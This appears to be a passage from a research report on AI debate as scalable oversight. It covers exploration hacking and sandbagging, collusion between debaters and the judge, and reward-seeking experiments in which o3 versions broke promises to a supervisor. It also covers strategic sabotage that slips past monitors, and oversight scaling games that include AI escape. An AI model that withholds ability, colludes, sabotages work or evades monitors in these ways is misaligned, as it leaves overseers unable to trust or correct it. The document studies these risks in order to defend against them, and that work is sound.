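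In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt suggests several signs that a model may be holding back. ("Sandbagging" is a broader term for a model deliberately performing below its ability.) A model might do much worse on one task than on similar ones, or performance might rise with model size and then fall. A developer could also change a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, it could repeatedly show a critic the same flawed experiment, sometimes described as safety research and sometimes as research on making models more capable. If the critic found the flaw far more often under one description, its misses under the other would be hard to explain by inability. The developer would learn little if the critic missed the flaw equally often under both.

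### Training critics on known flaws

The most direct countermeasure is to train critics on flaws that people have planted or already know about. A critic that doesn't point them out loses reward, and the developer can train it on examples of the right criticism. Redwood Research points out that this may not work for flaws that no person could have found, even if a person could understand them once the critic explained them. A developer most needs a superhuman critic for those flaws.

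The method may still reveal some flaws that people don't know about, because the model has to guess which ones they do know about. In the discussion of *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, one participant considers a model that withholds 50 things, each with an independent 5% chance of being known to the trainers. There is a 92% chance that the trainers know at least one. Training the model on that example might make it less inclined to withhold the others, which would reveal more hidden behaviour to train on, and so on.

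Nobody knows whether this chain reaction would happen. The Redwood notes describe earlier experiments on models that researchers had trained to do badly except under a particular condition. Demonstrations of good work usually restored the models' performance, even on somewhat different tasks. Reinforcement learning also worked, but too slowly to suggest a rapid chain reaction. These models probably didn't know they were underperforming, so a model with a reason to hold back might respond differently. Stastny and Shlegeris still think that using countermeasures carefully would substantially lower the risk.

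### Collusion

Known flaws also help against collusion, in which both debaters hold back. Debate is zero-sum, so two debaters that care only about winning have no reason to cooperate, but two copies of a model with a goal beyond winning might.

A reader of the debate safety case raised the possibility that the debaters might collude, and a UK AISI researcher replied that a debater gives up reward if it deliberately overlooks a flaw. Evidence that neither debater could gain much by playing differently would therefore also be evidence against collusion.

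Collusion with the judge is harder to rule out by searching for unclaimed reward. Buhl and colleagues expect to use a model that simulates human judgment as the judge, and this model could misrepresent what people would decide. If it ignored certain flaws, a debater would gain nothing by pointing them out, so the search would find no unclaimed reward. They suggest testing whether the judge can deceive and plan towards a goal. The judge needs only human-level ability in a narrow field, so a fairly weak model might be enough. They leave open whether the argument would work for more capable judges, and the UK AISI researcher acknowledges that the sketch doesn't address this kind of collusion much.

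### What is an exploration guarantee?

An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not forgoing substantial reward by failing to try better strategies. To express this in symbols, let R be a debater's average reward against its current opponent, and R* the highest average it could get against that opponent by playing differently. The developer wants to show that

R* − R ≤ δ

for both debaters, where δ is a small number. This is roughly what the safety case means when it claims that training has brought both debaters close to their best play. Jacob Pfau, one of its authors, said in a 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, that showing this essentially requires blocking exploration hacking.

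A model can still be holding back after its reward stops rising. The plateau shows only that small changes to how it debates no longer help, and a withheld argument may be very different from the arguments it currently makes.

Buhl and colleagues prefer this approach to looking for scheming, the deliberate pursuit of hidden aims. Detecting scheming would require a precise definition of it and a way to recognise it in a model that might be hiding it, whereas researchers already measure reward. The guarantee also covers unintentional failures, since R* − R is large whether the model is withholding a good argument or has never discovered it. A developer could therefore decide that training is incomplete without knowing which of these is the cause.

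The guarantee is useful only if the reward is sound. In Kenton and colleagues' trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. If that critic had met the guarantee, it would have been exploiting the judge as fully as possible. An honest critic that refused to pad its arguments would have failed to meet it, because it would have been giving up reward.

Even with a sound reward, the guarantee covers only the model's average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a model that deliberately loses one debate in 10,000 that it was certain to win lowers its average by only 0.0001. No realistic test would detect such a small difference. This is one reason the safety case applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can do only a little damage.

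Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching good play. Training might instead get stuck by accident, or take far too long. They note that a computer can efficiently find the equilibrium of a game small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debate is too large for that. Having to turn a model's shortcuts into long arguments could also slow training down. They also assume that the model isn't capable enough to use its knowledge of how training changes its weights to manipulate training.

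### How could a developer get one?

Buhl and colleagues list six ideas and say that they do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee from any of them.

Developers could train a separate model to predict how much more reward a debater would gain from further exploration. They could train it on runs where they already know how much the debater eventually improved. If it predicted that a debater with an average reward of 0.70 could reach 0.85, they would have reason to continue exploration. A prediction of no further gains would be reassuring only if the predictor had been trained on similar cases. The predictor might have no basis for estimating the value of an argument that only the strongest model could make.

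A developer could also compare the debater with a weaker model that it trusts. The trusted model writes n critiques of the same answer, and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If each critique has an independent probability p of winning, the chance that at least one wins is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is 95%. Training should let a capable model do on its first attempt what a weaker one manages in a hundred, so a stronger critic that wins only 60% of the time would look suspicious. But the comparison gives only a minimum for how well the stronger critic should do. If the trusted model can never find a certain kind of flaw, p is zero and more samples don't help. Selecting critiques that win also favours ones that fool the judge, so the developer would have to check that they were sound.

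In a third test, the developer freezes one debater, Alice, and continues to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice was already playing close to her best strategy, Bob's extra training shouldn't lower her reward much. A fall in her average reward from 0.50 to 0.49 would be some evidence that she was not holding back. A fall to 0.20 would show that her play had a serious weakness, but not whether the weakness was deliberate. The test also depends on Bob trying to win. If Bob is a copy of Alice and avoids the same arguments, her reward will stay high even if she is holding back.

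All of these tests rely on behaviour, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will require new ways of looking inside the model. One proposal is to develop formal explanations of how the model produces its behaviour, then use them to predict whether training stopped because the debaters reached good play or because they failed to explore. This would be the most direct way to tell inability from withholding. Another proposal is to use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to look for new training data that would affect reward unusually strongly. If a few examples would greatly improve a debater, it may already have the ability and not be using it. Researchers would still have to show that either method can distinguish withholding from an ordinary gap in training.

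The last idea is to build models that deliberately hold back and test countermeasures on them, as Jang, Falck and colleagues did in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). A countermeasure that worked on these models would make the problem less likely in similar ones, but a model that developed the behaviour by itself might respond differently.

### Does the guarantee contain most of the alignment problem?

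A commenter on the UK AISI post thinks developers can probably handle some cases of exploration hacking, up to some level of capability, but objects to using exploration guarantees to support worst-case claims. Suppose a model could win a debate by stating a password that it knows and the judge can check. If the model withholds it, training will never find it by trial and error, because a password of 12 random letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities. To cover this case, a guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals everything it knows that people can verify, which the commenter argues is almost as hard as aligning the model. Some of the model's knowledge may not translate easily into human concepts.

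The password example also shows a problem with the definition of R*. Taken literally, the definition implies that any debater could earn more by stating the password, even if it doesn't know it. A workable guarantee would have to compare the model's performance with what it could achieve using its own knowledge, so the developer would need some way to find out what the model knows.

The commenter's other objection is that debaters may never stop improving. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 50 points higher has a 57% chance of winning. If every month of training adds 50 points, each month's debater will beat the previous month's 57% of the time, and the developer will never see a natural place to stop. The developer needs to know how much skill is enough to bring out the knowledge the model already has. In mathematics, the developer could use an answer key to see that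 the debaters' answers had stopped getting more accurate even though the debaters were still getting better at winning, but open-ended research has no answer key.

UK AISI defends the approach by arguing that the problem is still better defined than scheming. It concerns performance against a clear objective, so researchers may be able to treat it as a standard problem in optimising reward. For example, they could design debates with a known best strategy and measure how much reward a model leaves unclaimed. They could not do the same for hidden aims without first agreeing on what counts as one. The sketch is also limited to models that are not extremely superhuman. UK AISI's argument is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point about knowledge that only the model has. Even with a clear objective, the developer can't tell how much reward the model is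 missing by not using that knowledge.

### Do trained models pursue their grader's approval?

Reinforcement learning might also make models seek reward so strongly that they rarely pass it up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, which in debate training would be the judge.

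Training on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

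For matters of coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured the difference in log-odds,

ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)],

where a is how often the model shows a behaviour when it thinks the grader prefers it, and b is how often it does so when it thinks the grader prefers the alternative. Applied to the broken promises, this measure rises from about 0.7 for the early version to 4.2 for the late one. On style, the late version also sided more with the grader against users and leadership, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and all of it comes from a single training run.

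These results are partly reassuring for debate. A debater whose goal is the judge's approval has a reason to use its best arguments, but also to exploit the judge's mistakes, and it may be honest only while it predicts that honesty will win. Continuing the debates and the training while the model is in use, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would maintain the incentive to win approval, but only for work that the model predicts the judge will assess.

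The results provide much less evidence about withholding. A model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between these motives, because both lead the model to do what it thinks the grader wants. But the motives could lead to different behaviour if winning a debate would change the aim the model is trying to protect. Kenton and colleagues instructed a generator to mislead, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the generator stopped following the instruction as soon as correct answers earned more reward.

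Højmark and colleagues measured whose preference a model followed when it could easily follow either, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model was using its full ability. They suggest the same method could measure other tendencies. To study withholding, researchers could give two copies of a debater opposite beliefs about whether winning will change its aims, then compare how many known flaws each copy points out. A large difference would be evidence of withholding. If there were no difference, researchers would still have to check that both copies had remembered and acted on the beliefs they were given, because Højmark and colleagues found that models do not always apply such beliefs in complex tasks.

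## When can debate show that a capability is too risky to use?

A developer that can't tell whether a critic is holding back still has to decide what to do with the model. Even when debate fails to produce good work, it might show that the developer shouldn't use the model for a particular task. But debates can go badly for many reasons, some of which have little to do with danger.

### Three different findings

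Suppose a company asks its model which of two training methods will make the next model safer. After 200 debates, the staff might conclude that they can't verify the model's answer, or they might catch the model inventing an experimental result. Or they might estimate that using the model for this work carries a 0.5% chance of a serious accident over the coming year, when the company accepts at most 0.1%. Any of these would worry the staff, but only the estimate is a risk signal in the full sense, because it lets them compare the remaining risk with an accepted limit.

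Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, bring definitions from safety engineering to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model that invents results is a hazard. To turn that into a risk, the company needs something like

risk ≈ N × b × m × c,

where N is the number of tasks, b the share of outputs that are harmful, m the share of harmful outputs that every safeguard misses, and c the chance that a missed output causes a serious accident. With 10,000 tasks, one harmful output in 10,000, safeguards that miss one in ten, and a 1% chance of an accident from each miss, the risk is 0.1%. The formula treats the tasks as independent, so it underestimates the risk from a model that picks its moment.

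An unverified answer adds to this risk only if someone acts on it, a mistake would do harm, and no other check would catch the mistake. A company that can settle the question with an experiment may not need the debate.

Bad behaviour is hard to interpret because the company sees only what it catches. Suppose debates expose nine sabotaged experiments. If debate catches 90% of sabotage, about one sabotaged experiment went undetected, but if it catches only 10%, about 81 did. To tell these situations apart, the company needs an independent estimate of how much sabotage its debates miss.

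Debate also can't detect when a correct answer is dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding came from capability tests. A debate about whether such an attack would work might just confirm that it would. The signals below concern a different danger, that the model's work is wrong or sabotaged and nobody notices.

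### When debate returns no answer

Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments even when the answer they support is true, so UK AISI describes it as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

Suppose a company asks its model 1,000 questions in each of two research fields, and debate returns no answer to 50 in one field and 700 in the other. The company has learned that it can't get much verified work in the second field, but not that the second field is more dangerous. Debate may return no answer about which of two training settings is better because they perform so similarly that any small error would change which comes out ahead, but then it would hardly matter if the company picked the wrong one. A question with a stable answer could still lead the company to do something disastrous if the judge got it wrong.

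The danger begins if staff use the model's unverified answers to those 700 questions anyway, as a tired researcher with a deadline may be inclined to do. A refusal to answer is a safeguard only if the company has decided in advance what staff may do when it happens.

The protocols also differ in how precisely they can locate the problem. In prover-estimator debate, the warning comes from a low average score over many questions, so it applies to a class of questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can show that a particular argument is too sensitive to errors, which would let a company reject that answer and keep the rest.

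A model could also produce these refusals on purpose. To keep its developer away from a line of safety research, it could offer only fragile arguments there, and the developer might wrongly conclude that debate doesn't work in that field. The developer would lose useful work and might never find out why.

### When the human judge might be wrong

The people judging a debate may reach a confident verdict because they share a mistake. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) warns that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. It reanalyses earlier work in which simple protocols seemed to succeed, and finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. People lose that advantage as models improve.

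UK AISI expects random errors in people's verdicts to cancel out during training, so its safety case focuses mainly on systematic errors. A developer can look for these in mathematics by comparing people's verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well. Where there are no known answers, the developer can check only for biases it already knows about. It also isn't clear how much systematic error a developer could tolerate.

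In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposes a rule that makes the debate itself allow for such errors. It starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share h of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater argues that a statement is true and a critic tries to refute it. The critic may overrule the human answer to some questions and substitute its own. It has to stay within the limit

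Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ h,

where x is a question drawn at random from an agreed distribution, and R(x) = 1 means that the critic overrules the human answer to x. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the statement wins only if some argument for it survives whatever answers the critic overrules within that limit. If no argument does, the developer learns that a plausible amount of human error could have changed the verdict.

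The critic can't write out its decision on every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of it before the debate begins. The frozen copy decides, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the human answer, and testing it on random questions shows whether it stays within the limit. Irving considers it a serious difficulty that the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

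#### Which questions should count?

The rule depends heavily on the distribution of questions used to measure human error. If the distribution covers 100,000 questions that people commonly face and h is 1%, the critic may overrule the answers to 1,000 of them. A specialised argument might rely on only 40 of them, so the critic could overrule all 40 answers and always defeat it.

A reader of the post raised this objection with an example from computing. The debate is about whether a certain program will ever stop running, and an oracle answers such questions in place of people. The critic can overrule every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. If the reader is right, the protocol would report uncertainty about almost any specialised question, including harmless ones.

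The alternative is to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to people. If people answer 99% of these questions correctly and a debate could lead to 1,000 of them, the critic could overrule only ten, and a well-supported argument might survive. But the developer would have to assume that people are this accurate however strange the questions are, and an untrustworthy debater has reason to choose questions that people get wrong. Irving expects to be able to infer the distribution of these questions from the behaviour of trained debaters, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown.

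In the discussion of the safety case, Irving described an approach based on the fact that people are usually right about the sort of questions they normally face. A protocol could report uncertainty when a debate takes them too far from those questions, which would be a useful warning for a company moving into a new research field. But unfamiliar questions aren't necessarily dangerous, and people are consistently wrong about some familiar ones.

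#### Who sets the tolerance?

The same reader asked how anyone could choose h without correct answers to compare with. The reply said that larger teams of experts with more time can give some idea of how often ordinary judges go wrong, but that in practice UK AISI would increase h until the protocol stopped making progress on the task, then reduce it a little. It acknowledged that this option "isn't amazing".

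A larger h makes the protocol more cautious, but less work gets done. It is sensible for a developer to set h by how much work it is willing to lose, but doing so changes what an alarm means. A successful debate then shows that the answer survived as much doubt as the developer was willing to allow, not that the remaining risk is below the accepted limit. To show that the risk is below the limit, the developer would have to choose h from evidence about human error and accept the lost work.

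### When the critic or the judge falls short

A company can also test the people and models that take part in its debates. Elasky and colleagues propose a pre-deployment audit based on their two conditions, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. They leave open whether the audit works on tasks without a clear right answer.

A failed audit means that the company shouldn't count debate as a safeguard for that task, but it doesn't show whether the task is dangerous. A critic may fail to outperform the judge because both recognise 99% of faulty programs, or because both recognise only 20%. The critic may also be withholding its ability. To tell whether the result is alarming, the company would have to measure how many faulty answers the judge approves.

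A fall in the judge's reliability is more informative. In the Google DeepMind training experiment, periodic tests with known answers would have revealed the unaided judge's decline early enough to stop training. Suppose the judge is the company's only safeguard and starts missing three harmful outputs in ten instead of one. If everything else stays the same, the risk in the earlier formula rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, above the accepted limit.

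That calculation assumes that the judge is about as reliable on open-ended work as on the test questions, which nobody can check directly. A sharp drop in the test score is therefore stronger evidence that the capability is risky than a steady score is that it is safe.

### When a safety case has a missing piece

UK AISI leaves some of the supporting evidence blank in its sketch of a safety case based on debate. For example, it isn't yet sure how to show that small errors wouldn't change the results on the relevant questions. One of its researchers thinks the weakest part is the claim that errors at the permitted rate can't cause a disaster, mainly because the restrictions on the model might not hold.

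If a company can't support one of the claims in its safety case, it hasn't shown that the risk is below the limit. This isn't evidence that the risk is above the limit, because the company may have lacked time to collect data, or nobody may know how to collect it. But a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, so under a strict rule the missing evidence would be enough to stop it from using the model, even if nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

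The claim that errors can't cause a disaster can also produce a risk signal in the full sense, because it involves a calculation. Suppose a model takes 1,000 actions in one run, 0.1% of its actions are harmful on average, and it needs five harmful actions to sabotage a research project. It then takes an average of one harmful action per run. If harmful actions occur independently, the chance of five or more in one run is about 0.4%, which is four times a risk limit of 0.1%.

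A model that can choose when to misbehave could do much worse. It could take five harmful actions in one run out of five and none in the others, which gives the same average. In general, the chance of sabotage in a run can be as high as

nε / Z,

where n is the number of actions in a run, ε is the error rate and Z is the number of harmful actions needed for sabotage. In this example, that is 20%. To bring this worst case down to 0.1%, the company would need an error rate of one in 200,000. Even with random test questions, demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 verdicts without a mistake.

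A company could therefore find out that the risk is too high much sooner than it could show that the risk is acceptable. If careful review turned up five harmful errors in 1,000 actions, the error rate would almost certainly be far above one in 200,000, and the company could stop reviewing. This makes debate more promising for ruling out a use of the model than for approving one, provided the reviewers can recognise harmful errors.

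The result can also change during deployment, because continued training may make the model more capable, and a more capable model might need fewer harmful actions to sabotage a project. If Z fell from five to two, the worst case in the example would rise from 20% to 50%, even if the error rate stayed the same.

### Can a developer predict when oversight will fail?

It would be better to know that debate will fail before training the model that defeats it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and give each model separate ratings for the two roles. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

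1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

This is the Elo formula, which gives a guard 400 points behind about a 9% chance of winning.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They theorize that performance in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, improves steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. Performance in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

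They then tried four games meant to resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a malicious change in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers for three rounds before a judge, who acts as the guard. The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four collections.

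The debate results looked encouraging. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. The same was broadly true of two other question sets, but on the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability. The results for Backdoor Code were less favourable, because general ability helped the opponent more than the guard.

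#### What happens at a gap of 400 points?

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 90% chance each would have an 81% chance together. For each game, they calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success when the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer.

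| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Success by random play |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost none |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate of the four, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Debate's rate is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect judgment. Engels and colleagues point out that the debate curve levels off near 50% because a judge can do that well by guessing, so the table can't show that debate is the safest of the four. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, although debate's can fall only slightly because it is already close to 50%.

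The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the experiments scored from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a range of only 274, and the fitted lines would have to continue unchanged well beyond it. The tests date from early 2025, when GPT-4o was the strongest model included, and today's models may follow different lines. The debaters also acted as adversaries because they were prompted to, and the experiment relies on the assumption that they won't cooperate to deceive the judge.

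A company could test its judge with progressively stronger debaters and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy declines. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure, which is not a good basis for deciding that a capability is too risky to use at a particular gap between debater and judge. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% to 65% as the gap widened, the company would have grounds to restrict the next model before it was ready. It could then repeat the measurement with each new model instead of extrapolating from old results.

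Even a reliable curve would give only the chance that oversight fails, so the company would still need to know how much harm a failure could do. Engels and colleagues note that other fields set numerical safety standards, such as an American requirement of fewer than one fatal event per 100,000 hours for aircraft. They also show that the risk grows with repeated exposure. If oversight fails with probability p on each occasion, the chance that it succeeds t times in a row is (1 − p)ᵗ, which drops below half by the seventh occasion when p is 10%.

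### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a company combines these signals into one alarm and applies it to 1,000 types of task. The model is unsafe to use for 10% of them. The alarm goes off for 80% of the unsafe types and 20% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms are correct, or about 31%. An alarm still raises the probability that a task type is unsafe from 10% to about 31%, so it deserves attention. Of the 740 types without an alarm, 20 are unsafe, or about 2.7%.

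How useful the alarm is depends on how the company responds to it. If the company carefully reviews each type that raises an alarm, it reviews 260 types instead of 1,000 and finds most of the unsafe ones. If it bans those types automatically, it gives up 180 safe uses to avoid 80 unsafe ones, which may be worth it if the harm could be catastrophic. Either way, 20 unsafe types pass unnoticed, and a single one could cause a disaster.

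The figures also depend on how dangerous the model is. If half of all task types were unsafe, 80% of the types that set off the same alarm would be unsafe, but so would 20% of the types that didn't. The absence of an alarm would therefore be less reassuring with a more dangerous model.

A company would probably estimate the 80% by planting known flaws in the model's work, and the model's own flaws may be harder to detect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. If the alarm caught only 20% of the real unsafe types, it would go off equally often for safe and unsafe types. It would then provide no information, and 10% of the types without an alarm would be unsafe.

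Some errors would go unnoticed because of how the protocol works. For example, a debater might define "safe" differently in two subclaims, so that each looks true on its own but the conclusion doesn't follow. UK AISI acknowledges that prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize this inconsistency, though cross-examination does.

Repeating the debates would help only if the second set had different errors. With an independent repeat, 64 of the 80 correct alarms and 36 of the 180 false ones would go off again, so 64% of the repeated alarms would be correct. Two debates between copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of the same work, expresses doubt that existing protocols such as debate have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

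### Accepting a cap on capability

A company that acts on these alarms will sometimes be unable to use some of its model's knowledge. In the comments on the debate safety case, Irving and the computer scientist Wei Dai discussed whether this is acceptable.

Wei Dai worried that judges in a debate would face questions unlike any they had considered before. People handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, which is slow and error-prone. Irving broadly agreed, and suggested that developers could write down part of a subject formally, check it against people's judgment of familiar questions, and then rely on people less for the harder questions. Wei Dai doubted this would work, because formal solutions to philosophical problems have tended to look good at first and later turn out to be flawed. His examples were decision theory, which concerns rational choice, and Solomonoff induction,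 an idealised rule for learning from evidence.

Irving thought those theories had held up better than that. He compared them to Newton's physics, which is wrong in some places but useful over a wide range. Wei Dai replied that nobody can say exactly where the theories are right. He expected that if developers built a system that used Newton's physics in place of human judgment for every question about physics, the result would be disastrous, especially if an adversary could exploit the errors.

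Irving proposed a "capability cap". The AI systems may have a better theory B that debate can't convey, but people know the range of conditions, such as speeds or energies, in which they have tested their own theory A. A debater should find it easier to convince them that a question lies outside that range than to teach them theory B. The company would then decline to use the model's answer to that question and keep using theory A elsewhere.

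This approach is weakest where it relies on people knowing the limits of their understanding. A physicist can measure how fast an object is moving, but there is no comparable scale for how far a question about AI safety lies from the ones people understand. People can also misread the evidence that they have reached a limit. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Some blamed an undiscovered planet, and the discrepancy wasn't explained until general relativity in 1915. A judge might similarly blame a strange debate on a poor argument when the problem is the judge's own theory.

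Another participant thought Wei Dai's worry covered two different problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a great deal of effort to find, and better protocols may eventually reach it. Others, including many in ethics, may have no true answer, so people have to decide what they want. More debate wouldn't remove a cap on questions of the second kind.

#### What if competitors don't accept the cap?

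Irving acknowledged that a cap is acceptable only in some circumstances. If several AI systems were competing and theory B gave a decisive advantage, a company limited to theory A would lose. He thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding that worst case. Wei Dai remained less optimistic and thought decision theory was more confusing than the comparison with physics suggests.

The same pressure could affect a company long before anything so dramatic happens. Suppose an alarm blocks 26% of task types, as in the earlier example, and a rival uses its model for everything. The cautious company loses useful work every day, while the rival may go years without an accident. Managers at the cautious company would be tempted to raise the accepted limit or declare the alarms false, which would be easy to argue because 69% of the alarms would be false. A fixed rule for reviewing alarms would help,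 as would an agreement binding competitors to the same limit, but debate can't provide either.

### From a signal to a decision

Before testing begins, the company should decide which uses it is considering, how much risk it accepts for each, and who has the authority to stop them. Otherwise it will set the limit after seeing the result, and its response to a warning from debate could depend on what it has found.

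| Finding | First response | What could reopen the use |
|---|---|---|
| No verified answer to a class of questions | Don't act on the model's answers to them | A sturdier argument or an independent experiment |
| The critic adds nothing to the judge | Stop counting debate as a safeguard there | A better critic, or evidence that the judge manages alone |
| The judge grows less reliable in training | Stop training and return to an earlier version | Stable results with a better judge or new rules |
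| The model has sabotaged its work | Suspend related uses and search for missed cases | An estimate of how much got through, with safeguards that stop it |
| Estimated risk exceeds the limit | Withhold the model from that use | Tighter restrictions and a new estimate |

Restricting how a model is used will often be more sensible than deploying it freely or withholding it. A company might let the model suggest experiments but not run them, or use it only for work that staff can check in another way. Withholding the model altogether makes sense if the company can't separate the dangerous uses from the others, or can't enforce the separation.

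#### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues' critique suggests that many AI safety cases would bring in such signals too late. They argue that work on these cases focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers make an aircraft safe through careful decisions throughout its development, not just by completing test flights without a crash. A safety case written at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

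In their view, a company should record each hazard, what it did to remove or reduce it, and how much risk remains. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner keeps reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle is harder to apply to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model could end human civilisation, the severity looks infinite, and even a negligible probability would seem to make the risk unacceptable.

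Their criticism applies less to the debate safety case than to many others, because that case relies mainly on how the developer trains the model. UK AISI says it took this approach partly because safety cases in other industries include arguments about how a system works. But the criticism is useful for anyone planning to use debate as an alarm, because a fall in the judge's reliability matters most during training, when the company can still change the reward. A company that waits until the release decision will have fewer options.

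### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI has moved some of these decisions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

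OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. A signal from debate could inform the decision to move a model from one stage to the next, but OpenAI's summary lists only alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring as safeguards.

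The two companies have also drawn different conclusions from concerns about misaligned behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. It cited a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Much of the disagreement was about how well the safeguards worked, and observing bad behaviour isn't enough to settle that.

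Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the companies' strongest models can be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal discussions, who describe models that have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", which is the situation debate is meant to prevent.

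Mills's account does not mention debate as an oversight method, and these sources don't show either company using it to decide whether to release a model, though both could be using it internally without saying so. The staff's doubts are serious evidence that something is wrong, but they don't come with a published estimate of the remaining risk or a limit to compare it with.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The debate safety case concerns a model used internally, where it helps its own developer with AI research and could sabotage the results. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one would still need to know when the judge can no longer tell good research from bad.

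## What does debate add to safety if its guarantees fail?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch fails if a developer can't support one of its main claims, but the debates may still prevent some harm. A reduction in some risk that doesn't depend on the whole safety case succeeding is called an incremental safety property.

Training a model with debate could make it produce harmful outputs less often, and using debate to check its outputs could help safeguards catch more of the harmful ones. A developer would benefit from either, even if they couldn't guarantee a particular error rate.

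### Which gains have researchers measured?

Elasky and colleagues found that some weak judges accept fewer wrong answers after a debate, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate slows reward hacking in mathematics. Neither team used a protocol with proven guarantees or showed that its models were debating as well as they could, so these gains don't depend on debate's guarantees.

When the weakened judge in the training experiment had the help of an extra reply, it started out less reliable than the normal judge, but its reliability fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

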